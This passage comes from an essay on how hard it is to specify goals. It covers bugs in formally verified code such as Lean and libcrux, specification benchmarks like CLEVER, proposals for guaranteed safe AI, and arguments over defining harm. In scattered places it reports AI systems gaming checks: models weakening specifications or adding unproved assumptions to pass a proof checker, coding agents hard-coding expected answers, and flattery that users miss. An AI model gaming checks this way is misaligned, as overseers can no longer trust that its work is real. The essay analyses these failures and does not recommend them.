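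A proof assistant can also rest on a faulty assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a false proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The false proof has to rely on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions, so a reader who checked the list could have spotted it. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

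*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run across several machines and have machine-checked proofs. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave wrong results. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were at the boundary between verified code and unverified code, such as the code that sends messages or writes files, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

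### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 critics found faults inside the specifications and proofs of a verified library as well as outside them. The library, libcrux, comes from the company Cryspen and provides cryptography, including new methods meant to resist quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specification or proof code. The table shows seven of the 13:

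| Fault | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the wrong order on some platforms | Unverified code | Decryption failures in the messaging app Signal |
| A message counter that could return to zero | Unverified code | Reuse of a number that must never repeat |
| A signature check with too high a limit | Unverified code | Acceptance of signatures that the standard rejects |
| A wrong rounding constant | Specification | None on the running program |
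| A missing conversion step in encryption | Specification | None on the running program |
| A claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof | None on the running program |
| A multiplication of x by x instead of x by y | Definition that later proofs assume | None on the running program, but proofs that rely on it are unsound |

The signature check looked reasonable but never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains that for one variant of the standard, certain numbers in a signature must be smaller than 130,994. The program compared them with 262,066 instead, a limit they could never reach because no number in that part of a signature can exceed 131,072.

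The rounding fault shows how a specification can be wrong while the program is right. To divide and round to the nearest whole number, one can add half the divisor, divide, and drop the remainder. In the simplest case of libcrux's decompression, the divisor is 2, so the specification should have added 1. Instead it added 1,664, the correct constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329:

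Correct: (0 + 1) / 2 = 0 after rounding down

Specification: (0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832

The program itself used the correct constant, so its answers differ from the definition's. A proof that the two matched would have failed and revealed the mistake. The build did not catch it because it accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) argues that even completed proofs would only have shown that the program matched the wrong definition, but that can't be right for this fault.

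Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had answered the first round of criticism earlier that day in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that over a decade, bugs had repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and platform code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He described libcrux as young, pre-release software whose documentation lists what is verified, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software meant its three examples to refute that last claim.

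The two sides also disagree about how often the proofs ran. Bhargavan says every code change must pass verification again. Symbolic Software found that the build skipped slow proofs by default and no automatic check ever turned them on. Both accounts could be partly true if the automatic checks ran only the faster proofs.

Cryspen fixed the signature check in March. Its *Security Policy* promises a public advisory for every release since February 2026 that fixes a bug. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted 16 faults in six Cryspen projects and had begun to criticise the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for verification.

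Bhargavan's post also mentions a more worrying case. HACL*, an older verified library that libcrux reuses, twice had errors in its specifications over nine years, and the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs. So the code had followed the wrong specifications, and a proof that code matches its specification can't expose an error that both contain.

### How to test a specification

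To test a specification, one can check whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, even before anyone has written the program. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, built a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with examples for this purpose. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting positions from 0. Its specification allows any k smaller than the length of the list, and sets three conditions on the result:

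- It is one element shorter than the original list.
- The elements before position k stay the same.
- Each element after position k moves one place to the left.

For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each wrong answer below breaks a different condition:

| Proposed answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4, 5] | Accept | All three conditions hold |
| [1, 2, 4] | Reject | The list is too short |
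| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Reject | An element before position 2 changed |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Reject | The last element should be 5 |

If somebody forgot the third condition, the specification would accept [1, 2, 4, 4], and the tester would know it was too weak.

The rule about inputs needs testing too. If it required k to be smaller than the length minus one, a program would not have to handle k = 4, a valid request to remove the last element of a five-element list. If it allowed k = 5, the program would have to remove an element that doesn't exist.

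These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to include. Ye and colleagues also try to prove that a new specification is equivalent to a trusted one, but someone has to write the trusted one correctly. At least two people reviewed every task in VERINA. Even so, *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that language models working on a translated version of the benchmark proved that no program could meet 12 of its specifications.

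### How well language models write specifications

In 2025 the best model on the VERINA benchmark, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but an accurate specification for only 52.3%. When given a program and its specification, it proved in 4.9% of cases that the program met the specification. Models have improved a great deal since then, as results on another benchmark, CLEVER, show.

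CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small tasks described in English. For each one, an agent has to write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification by a human expert, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested newer agents on the benchmark, and the best completed 59.

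Sosso and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. The automatic tests that Feng and colleagues used had flagged only 18.

In 15 tasks, the human author had written "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, a function that should return 0 for an empty list needs the rule "if the list is empty, the result is 0". If the author instead writes "the list is empty and the result is 0", the rule requires every list to be empty, so no program can satisfy it. In 21 tasks, the author had misread the English description.

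Sosso and colleagues also counted how often an agent wrote any specification that was a reasonable reading of the English. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 98.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 for 93.2% and Kimi K2.5 for 87.0%. Claude then wrote a program and proved that it met such a specification in 151 of the 157 tasks where this was possible. The agents themselves judged which readings were reasonable, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable. These figures are from May 2026 and are probably too low for current models.

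Proofs were a poor way to find the flawed reference specifications. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the 80. It wrote each program to fit the specification it was given, so the proof succeeded despite the flaw, as with HACL*. An independently written program, like the one in libcrux, is more likely to disagree with a wrong specification.

Sometimes a specification failed because the English description allowed more than one reading. The readings differed mostly on unusual inputs, for which an author can choose almost any rule. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of a task, the number of tasks with a match rose only from 61 to 65 of the 80 with a sound reference. A model can understand a description and still not guess which reading its author intended.

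Models also do much worse when they have to decide what is worth proving. In *VeriBench*, agents write a Lean version of a program and choose which theorems to state about it. Their theorems scored at most 0.11 out of 1 for coverage of the reference theorems. Some of the gap with CLEVER may come from the scoring, but the description of one small function that agents get in CLEVER already contains most of what the specification needs.

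Incomplete specifications can still be useful. Lahiri reports that when models wrote conditions for the outputs of functions in large Java projects, the conditions caught one in eight known real bugs.

A model can also cheat if it can edit the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for passing a proof checker could weaken what the program has to guarantee, narrow the inputs it has to handle, or add the missing part of the proof as an assumption. The training system therefore keeps the specification fixed and checks for unproved assumptions.

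### "A sufficiently detailed spec is code"

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that people who hope to save work by writing specifications instead of programs will be disappointed, because a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code, or something very like it.

The main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification in English and suggested that people ask an agent to build Symphony from it in any programming language. The document lists database fields, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and includes whole procedures in pseudocode. It is about one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code for a Haskell version. The result had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them,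 the program made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository.

Gonzalez's claim is true where every detail matters. If a program must wait one second before its first retry, two before the second and four before the third, the shortest precise description is a formula, and the program will contain the same formula. HTML5 likewise specifies parsing as a long procedure because no short rule covers all the choices that browsers have to share.

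The claim fails when a short condition rules out most wrong programs without fixing how a right one works, as with sorting.

*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* makes this point about SQL, a language for querying databases. A SQL query specifies the result, and the database chooses how to compute it. For example, if a query requests the names of all customers in Leeds who placed an order this month, the database can start with either the customers in Leeds or this month's orders. It can also return the names in any order unless the query specifies one. Expert users sometimes add instructions to make a query faster, so SQL also has some features of an ordinary programming language.

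Goldbach's conjecture gives a more extreme example. It says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose the specification is: "Print 'yes' if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 'no' if it is false." This is short and completely precise, and a one-line program that prints the right word would satisfy it. But a programmer can't tell from the specification which word is right, and mathematicians have been trying to find out for more than 250 years.

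Two tasks in CLEVER have this kind of difficulty by accident. One involves the Collatz sequence, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The specification is short, and so is a program that lists the sequence until it reaches 1, but proving that the program always stops would mean proving a famous conjecture. Sosso and colleagues therefore counted the task as infeasible.

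The length a specification needs therefore depends on how much its author is willing to leave open. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* suggests imagining that a company's biggest competitor may supply any program that meets the specification. For sorting, two conditions and a time limit might be enough. For a notes application, the competitor could make the text grey on grey and put the delete button where users expect "save", so the author would need many more rules. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that for a messy real-world application, the full specification is often longer and harder to write than the program.

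### Getting specifications from users and revising them

Few people will write all those rules, but people can answer questions about examples. The tool TiCoder asks users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Given the request "Find the shared elements from two lists," it can ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates, and the answer becomes a test for later versions.

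Proponents of secure program synthesis have suggested other tools. An agent could infer likely rules from existing code, or people could click through a program and note what each part should do. A fuzzer could look for varied behaviour for people to judge as good or bad. In a notes application, such a tool might find the conflict between two offline edits before any user lost work. The proponents see this mainly as a problem of designing good interfaces rather than better logic.

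In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that people have always produced specifications through back-and-forth. Nearly all programs start from vague requests in ordinary language, he notes, and a developer who hears "daily average" asks whether the customer wants the mean or the median. In his view, even a first version that misses the point helps people discover what they want.

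Brooker accepts that this works less well when wrong answers are hard to spot. Some of Brooker's colleagues have a tool that turns a written policy into formal rules, restates them for the user to check, and asks about contradictions. This helps if the user notices the mistakes. Expert reviewers missed that an empty list satisfied GPT-4's specification for finding shared elements, so a restatement should probably include examples of what the rules allow.

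*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* agrees that AI can help write specifications and that people should keep improving them, but argues that the final specification should be in an unambiguous language. Developers would store, test, review and debug it as they do code, and a tool would generate a new program and proof after each change. If a customer lost a note, for example, developers would add a rule to the specification instead of patching the program. The tool would have to produce proofs quickly, since developers may change a specification many times a day.

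A newly generated program might also store its data differently, so the new specification must require it to read the old data. Undocumented features are harder to preserve. According to the article, such features are bad, and automation may help people avoid them. That would not have helped the programs that relied on C's sorting function to keep equal items in their original order.

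## An AI system that causes no harm

Adding missing rules to a specification as problems appear works less well when the goal is an AI system that causes no harm, because some harms, such as an epidemic started with an artificial virus, are irreversible. The specification would have to be right before anything went wrong. It would also have to cover effects on people and the world, whereas a specification of sorting only has to cover lists.

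Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, since aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet very strict standards. They say testing is not enough, because users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it.

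### The three parts of a guarantee

The proposed guarantee has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of anything the AI system does. It needs enough detail to express the harms in question, and it has to represent how uncertain its predictions are, including cases where nobody knows the odds. It doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. A model for a self-driving car could treat it as possible that a pedestrian will step off the kerb at any moment, and the car would have to be safe whether or not the pedestrian did.

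The safety specification gives a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions) and a world model. The number could be the probability that somebody gets hurt. If society decided to accept a risk of one in a million, the system would have to satisfy

ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.000001

where ψ is the specification, π is the policy and m is the world model.

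The verifier checks whether this holds. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests and automated attacks fall in the middle, and only the top three levels give a strong guarantee.

Even a perfect proof of safety is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for 1,000 steps in the model, and the model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The system will then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the chance of error at each step is at most one in a million, this lower bound rises to about 99.9%.

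The specification also needs a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and every situation has a default utility, the utility one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better one.

Suppose a medical AI system gives a patient drug A, with an outcome worth 0.5, when drug B would have led to 0.8. The system harmed the patient if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4, even though the patient's outcome is the same. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to choose the utilities and the default, just as somebody has to choose the weights in a score for browsers. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point, and say that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

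Their examples vary a lot in difficulty. One is to translate a program from C to Rust, where the main requirement is the same as for a compiler. Another is to stabilise the climate without damaging the health of the ecosystem, and they don't define "health".

### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs first.

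ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning research shortly before applications closed, a decision it discussed in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). The programme would probably have selected no team, because its leaders expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. ARIA later cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now considers that hope disproved.

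Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. Ammann writes in a programme plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million meant for machine learning has gone into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

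For now, ARIA is mostly funding proofs about software and hardware, a much easier goal than an AI system that causes no harm. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, not because anyone had tried and failed to specify harm, so the change doesn't show that the original goal was impossible. But the specification problem remains. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. One part of the programme studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

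### A DNA synthesiser that never makes a dangerous sequence

One proposed use of such guarantees is to stop people from making dangerous viruses. A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want these machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. The rule looks simple:

for every sequence s: makes(s) ⇒ not dangerous(s)

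The hard part is defining "dangerous". The easiest definition is a list of known pathogens. Suppose the list contains only GATTACA. A machine that refuses only exact matches would still make GATTACC, so someone has to decide how close and how long a match must be. If the rule blocks any sequence that contains those seven letters, it will block a lot of harmless DNA, because a given run of seven letters turns up by chance about once in every 16,384 positions. Someone also has to decide whether the rule applies to each order separately or to everything a customer has ever ordered. People can make and write down all these choices, but the list will never include a pathogen nobody knows about.

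Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious version, in which the machine should reject any sequence that "could be used" to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences that are good for health. Read literally, these requirements conflict. Bacteria that carry the human insulin gene produce the insulin that people with diabetes inject, but an overdose can kill, so the machine should both accept and reject the gene. The requirement could instead be that the risk of harm stays below some limit, but the world model would then have to cover how the molecule affects the body, who will use it, and for what.

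A third version avoids the biology. An authority reviews sequences and adds a digital signature to those it approves, and the machine makes nothing without a signature:

for every sequence s: makes(s) ⇒ signed(s)

A machine that never makes anything would satisfy both the rule about listed pathogens and the rule about signatures, so each also needs a rule about what the machine must make. The ambitious version already has one, because it requires the machine to accept sequences that are good for health.

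| The machine makes nothing that… | What somebody has to define | What a proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| matches a list of pathogens | The list, and what counts as a match | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| lacks an approved signature | Who may sign, and how the machine checks | Mistakes by the people who sign |
| could harm people | Harm, acceptable risk, and the biology that connects them to a sequence | Errors in the model of biology |

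### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that we shouldn't expect strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats any time soon. Proofs are about symbols, and what happens in the world also depends on things the symbols don't capture. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check that its software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

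Dickson then considers what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Simulating a body would also require data about a real one to start from. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take about a million times as much.

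AI may not fix this soon enough. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, which it has, but saw much less reason to think it would produce accurate models of human biology before it became superhuman. By then, the guarantees would be too late.

Proponents reply that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems. It is true that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but engineers can design programs so that a proof is possible. They can do the same with machines. Nor does a proof always need a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, where x is its distance from the resting point and v is its speed. Its energy stays constant:

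E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). We know this limit holds at all future times without calculating the weight's path. The method works for systems with a simple quantity, like energy, that limits what they can do. Nobody knows of such a quantity for predicting whether a virus will make someone ill or what a large neural network will do.

Proponents' other main reply is that a machine can refuse unclear cases. If nobody can tell whether a sequence is safe, they argue, the synthesiser shouldn't make it until the person who wants it shows that it is safe. The version with signatures works this way. One reader of Dickson's essay complained that it attacks the most ambitious proposal and neglects narrower ones, such as machines that can't make certain known pathogens. That complaint seems fair, because the simulation argument is very strong against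 a proof that arbitrary DNA is harmless but doesn't apply to a proof that a machine checks signatures.

Refusing makes a system less useful, though. A synthesiser that refuses most new sequences can still do routine work, but an AI assistant that refused whenever it couldn't prove its advice harmless would refuse almost everything.

Another of Dickson's objections does apply to the narrow version. Even if a proof is correct, its user has to know that it describes the physical machine, and that the machine has no hidden back door or faulty part. Proponents suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, without which it can't operate. This would make an attack harder, but somebody still has to inspect the factory, much as the neutron-beam researchers relied on experts to vouch for the relays.

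Proponents also cite bridge design. Engineers follow design rules that they know to be reliable within certain limits, rather than simulating every atom in a bridge, and a proof assistant could check that a design follows the rules. But engineers learned many of those rules from repeated failures, and we can't learn that way from catastrophes that end civilisation. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a later failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

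Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence, arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. I don't think this follows. An AI system could understand one route to a disaster very well without anyone having a model that covers every route, which is what preventing disaster would require.

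### Property, specification, implementation and reality

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) separates four levels that help to locate these disagreements. A property is something that should always or never be true. A specification describes what the system does, the implementation does it, and reality is what people care about in the end. Errors can enter at each step from one level to the next.

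For the DNA synthesiser, the property might be that nobody catches a disease made with the machine. The specification is that it makes only signed sequences, the implementation is its code and circuits, and reality includes the laboratory, the staff and the virus. A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but not that the authority never signs a dangerous sequence or that nobody replaces a chip. The software in the Warsaw accident could have passed a similar proof, because the fault was a mismatch between what people needed and what the specification required.

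Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a widely used testing tool, but thinks that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem from whether the AI system is safe to whether the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why, and says that proving DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

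Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is a real advantage. The neutron-beam team would not have found that their model assumed a perfect network if they hadn't written the model down. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and people may trust it more because it comes with a proof.

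Hatfield-Dodds also objects that models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. This objection is weaker against the proposal as a whole, because a gatekeeper can check each output of an AI system without anyone understanding the system. A proof assistant already does this when it checks a proof written by a language model.

### Young's argument that nobody can fully specify harm

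These objections concern how hard it is to specify harm, but Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that a complete specification is impossible in principle.

The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether a situation is harmful, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy of O, written H(O), measures how uncertain the answer is before one knows anything about the situation. If a fraction p of situations are harmful, then

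H(O) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit if half of all situations are harmful, and 0 if all or none are. The mutual information I(O; I) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes:

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

Here H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the specification implies. By Young's theorem, I(O; I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

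Harm is defined outside the specification, so its definition contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would lack none of this information, so the specification cannot be complete.

The proof assumes that information is missing, which is what it is meant to establish. Something defined outside a specification can still be fully described inside it. Suppose I toss a fair coin and write the result in a notebook. The coin is outside the notebook, and its result has an entropy of 1 bit. But the notebook records the result, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and nothing is missing. Likewise, people knew what it meant for a list to be in order long before anyone defined it in Rocq, and the formal definition still captures it exactly.

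A later paper, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), bases the result on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing information can't add to what it reveals about its source. The inequality shows that I(O; I) can't be greater than H(O), but the two can be equal, as they are for the coin.

The conclusion could still be true of harm for other reasons. It holds whenever the specification doesn't distinguish between two situations and only one of them is harmful. Young gives the example of chemotherapy, which can be right for a patient who may recover and wrong for one who is dying. If these patients are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the treatment is right, and a rule based only on the drug removes none of it. In this simplified case, a rule based also on whether the patient can recover removes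 all of it. Whether we can always improve the rule this way depends on medicine and ethics, not information theory.

In Young's other main example, a system has to choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and treating one with a severe injury, and people disagree about which choice minimises harm. But the theorem assumes that every situation has a true answer, O, so it doesn't apply to this one if no such answer exists.

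Entropy doesn't measure such disagreement either, although Young proposes using it that way. If everyone agrees that a particular 250 of 1,000 cases are harmful and the rest are not, the entropy is still about 0.81 bits.

Young also suggests judging AI systems by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), where a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. A rule that forbids every action gives the same answer in every situation, so it removes no uncertainty and scores 0. By this measure it is the most dangerous kind of rule, even though a machine that follows it does nothing. A cautious rule can prevent harm without describing it completely, just as the synthesiser's signature check can. Young's suggestion of physical limits on a robot's speed or force works for the same reason.

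### Eckersley's impossibility theorems

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain conditions that most people find obvious. One of these theorems works roughly as follows. Suppose population A consists of 1,000 people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100.

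1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. Everyone in A gains and the new lives are worth living, so this isn't worse than A.
2. Make everyone equal at 2. If enough people gain, this is at least as good, because it removes a huge inequality.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is clearly better.

The last population must therefore be better than A. But most people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. If A is that good, the two claims contradict each other. The gamer, the journalist and the accountant ended up with a circular ranking because they wanted different things, but here a single person's convictions can produce one.

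Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should be able to treat some comparisons between outcomes as uncertain, rather than have an objective function that ranks every outcome. At least two comparisons in the circle must be uncertain, because the others would settle a single uncertain one. For example, if we were unsure only whether the last population is better than A, the three steps would imply that it is. Eckersley admits that it is hard to know what a system should do when it is uncertain. It could ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, but none of these is ideal.

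This argument is sound against one kind of specification, but it doesn't rule out specifying harm formally. A ranking with gaps is still a mathematical object that a machine can check. The theorem also concerns what makes one population better than another. Forbidding a synthesiser from making smallpox doesn't require settling that question, although specifying an AI system that plans healthcare for a whole country might.

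### Whether the goal has to be formal

Perhaps nobody needs to write down a definition of harm. Rašić used a list of websites to get a working browser from Claude, and a language model can often predict whether a plan would hurt someone.

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change how people see the problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, used to illustrate the problem with stories of wishes granted too literally. In one story by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish didn't specify that she should survive unhurt, or countless other things that people value.

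GPT-4 generally did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argues that such a model can therefore serve as the missing specification. Nobody has to list everything people value, because one can describe an outcome and ask the model whether it is good. This access is important to the argument, since knowledge that people couldn't get out of the model would be no use as a specification.

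People at MIRI answer that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. Humans know that sex evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Similarly, an AI system could know exactly what people want and pursue something else. Barnett accepts this and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that there were always two problems, stating the goal and getting an AI system to pursue it, and that the first now looks easier than MIRI expected.

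I think Barnett is right about ordinary requests. I am less sure that a model's judgement is good enough to be a target for another AI system to optimise. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, but human judgement works as well as it does partly because nobody is searching through millions of plans for one that fools us. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm can become unreliable once a system optimises for it, as Goodhart's law describes. Users failed to catch GPT-4o's flattery, and the AI judge for freelance work accepted more than twice as many projects as human judges did.

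Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that literal-minded failures will return where people write reward functions in code. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A language model learns common sense from human writing, but a reward function computes exactly what its code specifies. If a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera sees no dirt, it may learn to clean the room or to face the wall. Both behaviours would earn points even if the robot knew that its owner wanted a clean room.

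GenProg's empty lists were a failure of this kind, and GenProg had no common sense. Modern coding agents surely understand what a test is for, yet Regehr has seen them write the expected answers into a program. How often this happens in future will depend partly on how much of their training rewards passing automatic checks.

The robot's engineers could use a language model to judge its work instead of counting dirt-free minutes. The model would probably give a poor rating to a robot that faced the wall all day, but it might fail to detect that a robot had swept the dirt under the rug.

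## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and how this has been explained

Nobody in the eight cases started from a complete statement of what people wanted, but some had much better substitutes than others. The table compares the cases by their oracles and by three of Dodds's five marks: agreement, a clear boundary and stability.

| Goal | Oracle | Do people agree? | Clear boundary? | Does the goal hold still? | Left unstated |
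|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct C compiler | GCC and random programs | Yes, for safe programs | Yes | Mostly | Speed, code size, error messages |
| A reader for HTML or PDF files | Shared tests for HTML, conflicting viewers for PDF | On HTML, but not on faulty PDFs | Yes | Mostly | How to repair a faulty PDF |
| A browser that displays pages correctly | Chromium and 2.25 million subtests | Mostly | Blurred by pages that rely on Chrome | No | Which features matter most, security |
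| A better browser | Benchmarks and human judges | No | No, it includes competitors | No | Whose preferences count |
| A safe neutron beam or an accessible page | Prescriptions and layout rules | On most rules | For the parts | For the parts | Whether the patient recovers or the visitor can buy a ticket |
| A repaired bug | Tests and maintainers | Partly | Mostly | For one task | Code quality, untested features |
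| A program with a proof | A proof checker for the program, people for the specification | On compression, but not on a notes application | For libraries | For libraries | Code outside the proof, errors in the specification |
| An AI system that causes no harm | None that covers every harm | No | No | No | What counts as harm |

Every row has an entry in the last column, including the compiler's. Coding agents still made a lot of progress when an oracle could identify individual failures, as GCC did for Carlini and Chromium did for Rašić. The better browser and the harmless AI system do badly in all the other columns, but these failures aren't independent. For example, a goal that depends on competitors also changes whenever they do. Because the eight cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled, the table can't show which column matters most.

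Researchers have offered several explanations for why goals are hard to specify, most of them long before language models existed. Each explains some of these cases much better than others.

### Goals in the world, programs at its edge

People usually want something to happen in the world, but a program controls only its own outputs. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The turnstile's software receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It can't detect that a visitor has entered, and it can't make anyone pay.

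Let c be the number of coins so far, p the number of pushes and e the number of entries. The zoo's requirement is

e ≤ c

The software can't check this because it doesn't know e. But nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, so e is never greater than p. Nobody can push a locked barrier either. The software can therefore count coins and pushes, and keep the barrier locked whenever the two numbers are equal. As long as the lock closes before the next visitor can push, this ensures that

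e ≤ p ≤ c

University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives names to the parts of this argument, using definitions from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson. The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true. Domain knowledge K is what is true of the world whatever the program does, such as that a locked barrier doesn't move. The specification S is something developers can implement directly. The argument needs all three:

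K ∧ S ⇒ R

A proof about the software establishes only S. If visitors can climb over the turnstile, K is false, and people can enter without paying even if the software satisfies S. In the Warsaw accident, the engineers' specification likewise relied on a false assumption, that wheels on a runway always turn.

The zoo also requires that anyone who has paid can enter. Jackson and Zave point out that no software can ensure this, since other visitors or a police cordon could block the way. The machine can only avoid preventing entry itself. They also ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. Jackson and Zave propose writing down exactly which events the requirement refers to. This makes the requirement clear, but the customer still has to choose it.

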